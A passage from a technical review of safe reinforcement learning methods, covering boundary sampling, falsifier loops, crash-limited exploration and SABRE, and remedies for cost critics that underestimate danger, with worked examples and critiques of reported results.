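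| | Pontryagin sampling | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlap, 2 layers, 30,000 epochs** | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| **Overlap, 2 layers, 70,000 epochs** | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| **Overlap, 3 layers, 30,000 epochs** | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| **Overlap, 3 layers, 70,000 epochs** | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| **Failure rate, 2 layers, 30,000 epochs** | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| **Failure rate, 3 layers, 30,000 epochs** | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **Failure rate, 3 layers, looking 4.5 seconds ahead** | 0.16 | 0.35 |
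| **Failure rate, 3 layers, looking 6 seconds ahead** | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Each figure is an average over four networks. The advantage of boundary sampling was largest for small networks with little training, and it narrowed as training went on and failure rates fell to as low as 0.08. Boundary sampling seems to make training more efficient, and a larger budget for uniform sampling can make up part of the difference.

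The overlap is the area shared by the learned and reference safe sets, divided by the total area they cover. An exact safe set was infeasible to compute, so the reference was a learned network with more capacity and training. It may share some errors with the networks compared with it. Dallas and colleagues do not say which sampling method they used to train the reference. If they used their own, the comparison would favour their method.

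Overlap also treats misses and false alarms alike. A value of 0.73 could mean a safe set that is 37% too large, with many unsafe states rated as safe, or one that is 27% too small, with none. A more informative plot of the sets shows that the network with uniform sampling produced an overly optimistic safe set, while the one with Pontryagin sampling reproduced the shape of the reference. After 50,000 epochs, the overlap for uniform sampling with two layers was 0.46. If that network's safe set contained the whole reference set, 54% of the states it rated as safe were unsafe. The failure rate might distinguish misses from false alarms, but the paper never defines it.

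The researchers also tested their filter on a real car on a closed course. It slowed the car from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second before the turns and kept it on the track. In one turn, a simulation suggested that the driver's own steering would have taken the car off the road. The researchers did not compare the filter with a uniformly sampled one on the real car.

The method depends on an accurate model of the motion, which most cost critics lack. A learned simulator could replace the accurate model, but errors in the simulator would cause errors in the calculated boundary.

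### Searching for the misses themselves

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, searched directly for dangers that a network had missed. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as an engine controller that changes mode. The network predicts whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a time limit. A simulator or a program that checks reachability supplies the true answer for any state, so there is no bootstrapping. The training loop works as follows:

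1. A falsifier looks for states where the network's output differs most from the true answer. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates found so far.
2. The system keeps the missed dangers and discards the false alarms.
3. The network trains further on the missed dangers, and the search starts again. The loop ends when the falsifier finds no more.

Unlike boundary sampling, this search uses the true answers, so it could in principle find the ice patch. Phan and colleagues prove that the misses disappear with high probability if the falsifier finds a miss whenever one exists, the network learns every unsafe example it is given, and the network's false-alarm rate is no higher on its training data than on new data. The first condition is hard to guarantee for a small, isolated danger.

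On three of the four systems tested (a model of a nerve cell, a quadcopter and a helicopter), the loop eliminated all misses in the test data within 5 to 10 rounds, with a slight rise in false alarms. The starting miss rates were already low, at 0.12% of all test states for the nerve cell and 0.04% for the quadcopter. The training data for those two systems were half unsafe, and if the test data were too, the shares of unsafe states missed were about twice as high. With 5,000 unsafe test states and no misses, the true false-negative rate could still be up to 0.06% by the 3/n rule.

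The fourth system, an engine and its controller, was much harder. The falsifier found about 70 misses in every round. After 150 rounds, misses had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15% of all test states, while false alarms had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%, or about 13 extra false alarms for every miss removed.

Lowering the threshold added fewer false alarms per miss removed over part of that range. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.34 reduced misses from 0.33% to 0.21% and accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which implies about two extra false alarms for each miss removed. Removing the last misses probably adds more false alarms per miss than removing the first, so the two ratios are not directly comparable. But lowering the threshold also eliminated the misses for the nerve cell and the quadcopter, while reducing accuracy by 0.37 and 0.12 percentage points, respectively.

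The loop trains only on unsafe states that the network predicted were safe, so it always pushes the network towards predicting "unsafe". A plot for the nerve cell shows the predicted unsafe region growing until it covers the states the network had missed, along with some safe states. To sharpen the boundary, the loop would also have to train on safe states that the network predicted were unsafe, which the search discards.

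### Crashes as the price of information

Bisection found the braking distance in ten tests, but five of them ended in a crash. An agent that must learn in the real world can tolerate only a few crashes, but it won't find the boundary if it always stays on the safe side.

In the braking example, locating the boundary to within 10 centimetres means choosing among 1,000 intervals. With k tests and at most c crashes, researchers can distinguish at most C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,c) intervals, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k tests.

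| Crashes allowed | Tests needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| **No limit** | 10 |
| **3** | 19 |
| **2** | 45 |
| **1** | 999 |
| **0** | Impossible |

If only one crash is allowed, the car must move closer in 10-centimetre steps until it hits the wall. Allowing a second crash reduces the number of tests by more than 950, while going from three allowed crashes to unlimited crashes reduces it by only nine. If no crashes are allowed, the car cannot safely try any distance shorter than those already known to be safe.

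Yang and colleagues let their violation-seeking second policy crash because it runs in a simulator. Other researchers allow some risk during exploration but limit it. SAMBA, which Alexander Cowen-Rivers and colleagues proposed in 2020, encourages an agent to explore where new data would most improve its model of the environment, but limits the average of its worst outcomes.

ActSafe, which Yarden As and colleagues proposed in 2024, is stricter. It considers only plans that its model predicts to be safe even under pessimistic assumptions, and favours those that explore parts of the system where the model is most uncertain. As the model improves, more plans qualify. Under regularity assumptions about the system and its constraints, the agent provably stays safe during learning and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time.

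Locating the safety boundary without crossing it is much easier when the feedback is a number. If a car brakes 50 metres from an obstacle and stops with 10 metres to spare, that one test shows that it needs 40 metres to stop. If the only feedback is "no crash", the same test shows only that 50 metres is enough.

### Asking instead of trying

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) deals with the harder case of yes-or-no feedback. Between episodes, its algorithm, SABRE, can query an oracle, such as a person, about whether an action would be unsafe in a state the agent has already visited. For example, if a cleaning robot has stopped at the top of a staircase, the oracle can say whether rolling forward would be unsafe without the robot having to try it.

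SABRE uses the strictest selection rule, disagreement among all hypotheses that fit the data:

1. It keeps every candidate safety rule that fits the labels so far, and allows only policies that all these candidates rate as safe.
2. It rewards the agent for reaching states where the candidates disagree about some action.
3. It asks the oracle about the disputed actions in those states and discards the candidates that the answers contradict.
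4. After many repetitions, it trains the agent on the real reward, still using only policies that all the remaining candidates rate as safe.

SABRE treats every disputed action as unsafe until labels show whether it is safe. It therefore misses no unsafe actions, but early on it wrongly flags many safe ones. The set of permitted policies grows in rounds, one for each step of an episode.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

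- **Learning algorithm.** The agent has a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy for any reward and tries only permitted policies along the way.
- **Safety rule.** The true rule is among the candidates, and the agent knows one policy that is always safe.
- **Coverage.** A limited number of safe policies is enough to cover the states that safe policies can reach.
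- **Disagreement.** As the candidates get closer to the true rule, the share of states on which they disagree shrinks in proportion.

Under these assumptions, the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training. With high probability, its final policy is within a preset tolerance ε of the best safe policy. The number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, for the same reason that bisection needs few tests. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 takes at least 100 times as many episodes but only about three times as many labels.

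Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial problem with 21 hidden states, four actions and episodes of five steps. Over 7,000 episodes, it took no unsafe actions, reached a near-optimal return and queried labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. PPO, which has no safety rules, took many unsafe actions. The safety rule was a linear function of features the agent observed, so the true rule was among SABRE's candidates by design.

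The second assumption is the hardest to meet outside such problems, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee fails without it. If the class is broad enough to be sure of containing the true rule, its rules may disagree almost everywhere, leaving the agent able to do little beyond its known safe policy. For the cleaning robot, that policy could be to stand still, but a car moving at 20 metres per second can't stop instantly.

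The labels also have to cover delayed danger. A person can easily label rolling off a staircase as unsafe, but to judge whether waiting another tenth of a second before braking is unsafe, they would need to know the stopping distance that the agent is trying to learn.

### When no new samples are possible

An offline method cannot collect new samples, so it depends on how well its dataset covers the boundary. In the test by Keswani and colleagues described earlier, agents trained on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost incurred no cost. Training only on cost-free trajectories was not feasible because they made up less than 3% of the datasets.

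| Task | Trajectories kept | Average cost of a kept trajectory | Return, low-cost data | Return, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AntVelocity** | 449 | 10.46 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| **Hopper** | 448 | 18.87 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 499 | 10.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

On average, the kept trajectories still exceeded the cost limit of 10 that the trained agents had to meet. The Hopper data contained about 8,450 units of cost, which should mean thousands of violating steps. Cost in these tasks comes from exceeding a speed limit. A run that exceeds the speed limit only briefly has steps just above and just below it, while a run that stays far above it has many violations but few steps near the boundary. Removing the highest-cost runs may therefore have raised the share of samples near the boundary.

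The agents could have incurred zero cost even if the critic placed the boundary inaccurately. An overly cautious critic could produce this result. So could a critic that missed most dangerous actions, because the method keeps the robot's actions close to those in the data and might never propose a dangerous one. Keswani and colleagues measured their critic's error rates only for agents trained on the full data, and they did not measure them on Hopper.

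Hopper's return may be lower because the critic became too cautious, the remaining data contained fewer fast runs to learn from, or the dataset was too small. A separate experiment with a random 25% of the trajectories partly tests the effect of dataset size, but it did not include Hopper or AntVelocity. In that experiment, HalfCheetah's return fell only from 0.95 to 0.90, while the average cost on a task in which a drone flies in a circle rose from zero to 53% of the limit.

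Researchers could check how the low-cost data affected the critic by testing both critics on the same states and actions at speeds just above and just below the limit, using the simulator to determine which are unsafe. A critic that had come to overestimate costs would raise more false alarms just below the limit, while one that had come to underestimate them would miss more unsafe actions just above it.

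## Can pessimism or denser cost signals replace missing failures?

A critic can underestimate danger even when half its data are violations and its samples cover the boundary well, because the policy favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates and avoids those whose cost it overestimates. The errors that affect behaviour are therefore mostly underestimates.

### Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates

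Suppose an agent can choose between two actions that both have a true cost of 0.2. The critic's estimate for each is off by 0.1, upwards or downwards with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average. The lower of the two is 0.1 in three cases out of four and 0.3 in the fourth, which averages 0.15. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.1. In general, if ε is an error that averages zero for each action:

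E[ min over a of ( Q(s,a) + ε ) ] ≤ min over a of Q(s,a)

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) both trace constraint violations to this inequality. It mirrors a familiar problem with rewards, where an agent that picks the highest of several noisy estimates overestimates its return.

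Bootstrapping accumulates this error, just as it does for a network that settles below its targets. Suppose a crash is certain, the discount is 0.97, and the estimate falls short by 0.05 at every step, as with the two actions above. With a threshold of 0.1, the situation is then classified as safe 15 or more steps before the crash, instead of 76 or more.

This is the worst case, in which the policy always takes the action with the lowest estimated cost. Under a Lagrangian penalty, the policy weighs cost against reward, so the bias grows with λ. It also grows with the size of the critic's errors, which are probably largest where the critic has seen few failures. Rare violations can therefore strengthen the bias even though they don't cause it.

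Wu and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes and found severe underestimation on two tasks in a Lagrangian method that trains from a replay buffer. Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation in two other methods. These measurements don't isolate the cause, because a critic trained on too few violations would also underestimate cost. In Gao and colleagues' pseudocode, the critic also learns from the current policy's sampled costs, without taking a minimum, so the inequality may explain only part of their result.

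### Raising the estimates of unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, countered optimism by adding a term to the critic's loss:

loss = α·( E_data[Q(s,a)] − E_policy[Q(s,a)] ) + ½·E[ (Q(s,a) − target)² ]

The first average uses actions from the replay buffer, and the second uses actions that the current policy proposes in the same states. Minimising the loss lowers the critic's output on the buffer's actions and raises it on the policy's. For a critic that fits every pair exactly, setting the derivative to zero gives:

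Q(s,a) = target + α·( share of proposals / share of buffer − 1 )

The table shows the effect in one state with α = 0.1.

| Action | Share of the policy's proposals | Share of the buffer | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New favourite** | 60% | 10% | +0.50 |
| **Familiar** | 39% | 70% | −0.04 |
| **Nearly abandoned** | 1% | 20% | −0.10 |

The added term raises the estimate by 0.28 on average over the policy's proposals, and it can never lower this average. It therefore makes the critic pessimistic about the policy as a whole but not about every action. If the action the policy has nearly stopped proposing has a risk of 0.19, its estimate drops to just under 0.1, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would let it through.

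The pessimism term compares only how often actions occur under the policy and in the buffer, so it can raise the cost estimate of a new action even if the buffer contains no violations. But if the policy proposes the same actions as the buffer, the term has no effect and can't correct a critic that underestimates the danger of familiar actions.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also bound the failure probability after each policy update:

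failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the allowed probability, ζ the sampling error, Δ the average overestimate, and δ the limit on how far the policy may change. ε_C is the largest difference in any state between the average cost of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's. Pessimism tightens the bound through Δ, but the last term is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it equals about 1,400·ε_C, so unless Δ is large, the bound exceeds 1 when ε_C is above about 0.0007.

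In experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, simulated robots had to avoid traps, push a block without toppling it or moving it out of bounds, or walk without falling. The agent drew up to 100 actions and took the one with the lowest estimated risk. This favours actions whose risk is underestimated, so the critic must be pessimistic enough to offset that bias. The method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. A critic ensemble and the established method of constrained policy optimisation also reached almost no failures, but later in training. Quite a few failures occurred even when the allowed failure probability was zero, mostly in the early episodes. The researchers attribute these to the critic's errors before it had learned much, which is when a critic has the fewest failures to learn from.

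### Upper bounds from an ensemble

Wu and colleagues use several critics and act on an upper confidence bound, which is the average estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation between critics:

Q_UCB = mean(Q₁, …, Q_E) + k·std(Q₁, …, Q_E)

Suppose four critics give an action risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.25. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so the bound is 0.14 with k = 0.5 and 0.28 with k = 2. Wu and colleagues used four to six critics and k = 0.5 on almost every task. The bound affects the policy and λ, but each critic trains on its own earlier estimates. Pessimism therefore does not build up through bootstrapping, but it also does not stop a single critic's underestimates from building up.

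The bound rises with disagreement among the critics, so it fails when none of them has trained on the relevant failures and all predict a low risk, as they might for the ice patch in the braking example. If the four critics output 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 for a lethal action, the bound with k = 2 is 0.025, and reaching a threshold of 0.1 would take k = 17. Wu and colleagues' critics train on the same data and differ only in their initial weights. Giving each critic a different random sample of the buffer would not help if the buffer contains no failure of that kind.

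Their results include a mild version of this problem, with weaker pessimism on a task where violations were scarce. The upper bound overestimated cost early in training on a running task but not on PointButton2, in which a robot must press buttons while avoiding obstacles. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the sparse costs on PointButton2, which are harder to learn.

Raising k generally reduced cost, but setting it too high reduced reward. With k = 0, the agent violated the constraint much more often and never learned to satisfy it on two of the tasks. To recover some of the lost reward, the method also increases the penalty when the estimated cost is above the limit and reduces it when the cost is below. This steadies the policy, so new data accumulate in the region it visits and the critics begin to agree there. That agreement is based on real data, but it provides little information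 about actions the policy has stopped taking.

They also tested the method for four weeks on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the constraint was each advertiser's target return on spending. In the last week, 17.3% of outcomes violated the constraint, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and total payments were more than twice those of the best of the four. Because violations were so common, this test provides little evidence about how the method would perform when they are rare.

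Later systems also use pessimism, as Ju and colleagues do with their five critics. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train their cost critic pessimistically on a fixed dataset and keep the policy close to the behaviour in that dataset.

A simpler variant takes the higher of two critics' estimates, which equals the upper bound with k = 1. Gao and colleagues found that it reduced underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to the two networks making similar errors. The noisy-action example suggests another reason, which is that the more actions the policy can choose from, the more pessimism it takes to offset the bias from selecting the lowest estimate. With two critics whose errors are independent, the lowest estimate among two actions averages 0.21, slightly above the true 0.2. Among ten actions, it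 averages 0.11, only slightly above the 0.10 from a single critic.

### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' own remedy, MICE, raises cost estimates near violations that the agent has already committed. It stores states that incurred a cost in a memory, and each new state receives an added "intrinsic" cost that depends on its distance l from the 10 nearest stored states:

c_I = √( Σ 0.001 / (l² + 0.001) )

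Before normalisation, a state identical to ten stored ones gets an added cost of 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from all ten, the added cost is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. (The method measures distances after compressing each state with a fixed random projection, which saves computation.) The critic then trains towards the target

c + β·c_I + γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]

The added cost works like the fear penalty of Lipton and colleagues, but it enters the critic's target, so bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states.

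To avoid making the critic too cautious, MICE adjusts β after each update:

new β = max( γⁿ·( β − α·error / c_I ), 0 )

In this formula, the error is the critic's estimate minus the discounted cost of recent episodes, α is the learning rate and n counts the updates. An underestimate raises β and an overestimate lowers it. The proof that the critic converges to the true value requires the added cost to vanish over time, and the factor γⁿ makes it do so. But the added cost vanishes even if the critic still underestimates the true value. With γ = 0.99, the factor is below 0.01 after 459 updates. The proof also assumes a finite problem and a separate table entry for each state-action pair, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

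The memory holds unsafe states from the previous round of data collection, which keeps it relevant to the current policy, but a round without violations adds nothing new. The safety paradox that Yang and colleagues describe could therefore affect the memory as well as the critic. The memory also can't be used to identify a kind of failure the agent has never experienced, unless that failure resembles a stored one. Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing datasets where unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, as in driving.

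The MICE experiments covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six runs of 10 million steps each and a cost limit of 25. The MICE critic's average error approached zero, though such an average can still hide missed dangers. Cost estimates from two established methods and a version with two critics stayed too low. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less often than the established methods, and never on the running tasks, with similar or higher returns. The paper shows these results only as curves.

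### Spreading the cost over earlier steps

Other methods change the cost signal itself so that less of it has to propagate back from the failure. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* spreads the cost of a failure over the steps leading to it. A network processes each recorded run step by step and predicts whether the run will end in a violation. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the true total.

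| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crash: prediction** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| **Crash: assigned cost** | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| **Near miss: prediction** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | |
| **Near miss: assigned cost** | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

Every run keeps its original total cost, so every policy keeps its original expected cost. The same policies satisfy the constraint, and the best of them is still the best, even if the network's predictions are poor. The critic's regression becomes easier because many steps now have their own cost. In the crash above, step 3 receives a cost of 0.25 immediately, so the signal doesn't have to pass back through steps 5 and 4 first.

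The proof sums costs without discounting, although the paper defines its problem with a discount. With γ = 0.97, a cost of 1 at step 100 adds 0.048 to the discounted cost at the start, but 0.064 if redistribution moves it to step 90. Redistribution therefore raises the discounted cost of a failure, which is conservative. It leaves the optimal policy exactly unchanged only without discounting.

Redistribution also changes what the critic's output means. At step 5 of the crash, the remaining cost is 0.20 even though the crash is certain, because steps 1 to 4 have already received the rest. The better the network predicts, the closer the remaining cost gets to zero in states where a crash is already certain. A penalty still works, since it compares actions and the earlier costs are the same for all of them. But a filter that treats the output as the probability of a future violation could rate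 the last step before a crash as fairly safe.

In tests on highway driving and a robot arm that had to avoid a hazard, redistribution reduced violation rates about fivefold. On the driving task, return did not fall significantly (p = 0.35), but with so few training runs the test could easily miss a moderate loss. The method's performance also dropped less than its rivals' when the researchers moved the failure labels by up to 15 steps or flipped 20% of them.

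These tests do not cover rare failures. The recorded drivers ignored safety and collided often, so costs were sparse within each run but failing runs were common. If only one run in 1,000 failed, the prediction network would have the same class imbalance as an ordinary critic and could learn to predict "safe" for every run. The correction would then put nearly the whole cost back on the last step.

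*TraCeS* also learns costs for single steps from labels on whole runs, but it multiplies a factor for each step instead of adding step costs as redistribution does. Each factor is between 0 and 1, and their product is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. A step's cost is the negative log of its factor, so a step that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.45 has a factor of 0.5 and a cost of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Costs are never negative, so a driver gets no credit for escaping a dangerous situation.

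This method makes the constraint stricter. It limits the average logarithm of the probability instead of the average probability, in order to turn a product into a sum. If 90% of runs must be acceptable, the cost budget per run is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. Suppose the model gives acceptable runs a probability of 1 and unacceptable ones 0.01. Each unacceptable run then costs 4.6, so the budget allows only 2.3% of runs to be unacceptable instead of 10%.

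On eight simulated tasks, the method kept the average cost below the limit of 25 without access to the true costs or the limit. A simpler method with the same information exceeded the limit on five of them, despite using more labelled runs on every task. Its returns were 1% to 21% lower on seven tasks, and higher on the eighth, than those of a standard Lagrangian method with access to the true costs. Here too, the labels marked runs whose total cost was too high, and the experiments did not make such runs rare.

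Two further methods change the critic's inputs instead of its targets. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Kaustubh Mani and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how many steps remain before a cost occurs and adds that prediction to the agent's state. Feasibility-consistent representation learning (Zhepeng Cen and colleagues, 2024) trains the network's internal features to predict future states and a safety score that varies more smoothly than the raw cost. Steps without a violation help train these features, so the critic could learn more from a few failures. Both methods still need some failures to learn which features signal danger.

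### What the extra caution costs

The papers on pessimism and denser costs report returns and violations but not false-alarm rates, so lost reward is the main available measure of excess caution.

| Remedy | Which estimates or costs it raises | Reported effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Conservative critic** | Actions the policy proposes more often than the buffer contains them | Similar or better than rivals, but slower learning with a stricter limit |
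| **Ensemble bound** | Actions on which the critics disagree | Lower if k is too high |
| **Memory of unsafe states** | States similar to recent violations | Similar or better than rivals |
| **Cost redistribution** | Steps at which the predicted risk rises | No significant loss in a small test |
| **TraCeS** | Steps at which a run becomes less acceptable | 1% to 21% lower than with true costs on seven of eight tasks |

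None of the main comparisons for these five methods included two-buffer replay or any other oversampling of failures. The closest was in the redistribution experiments, which included a classifier trained with focal loss. Redistribution led to fewer violations, but the classifier also used a different cost signal, so the result doesn't show how redistribution compares with rebalancing. Wu and colleagues did not compare the ensemble bound with an asymmetric loss, which would have been a natural comparison because both raise estimates where targets or critics vary.

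Gao and colleagues checked whether their method does more than make the critic cautious everywhere. They replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimates of safe and dangerous states equally, so it cannot help the policy tell them apart.
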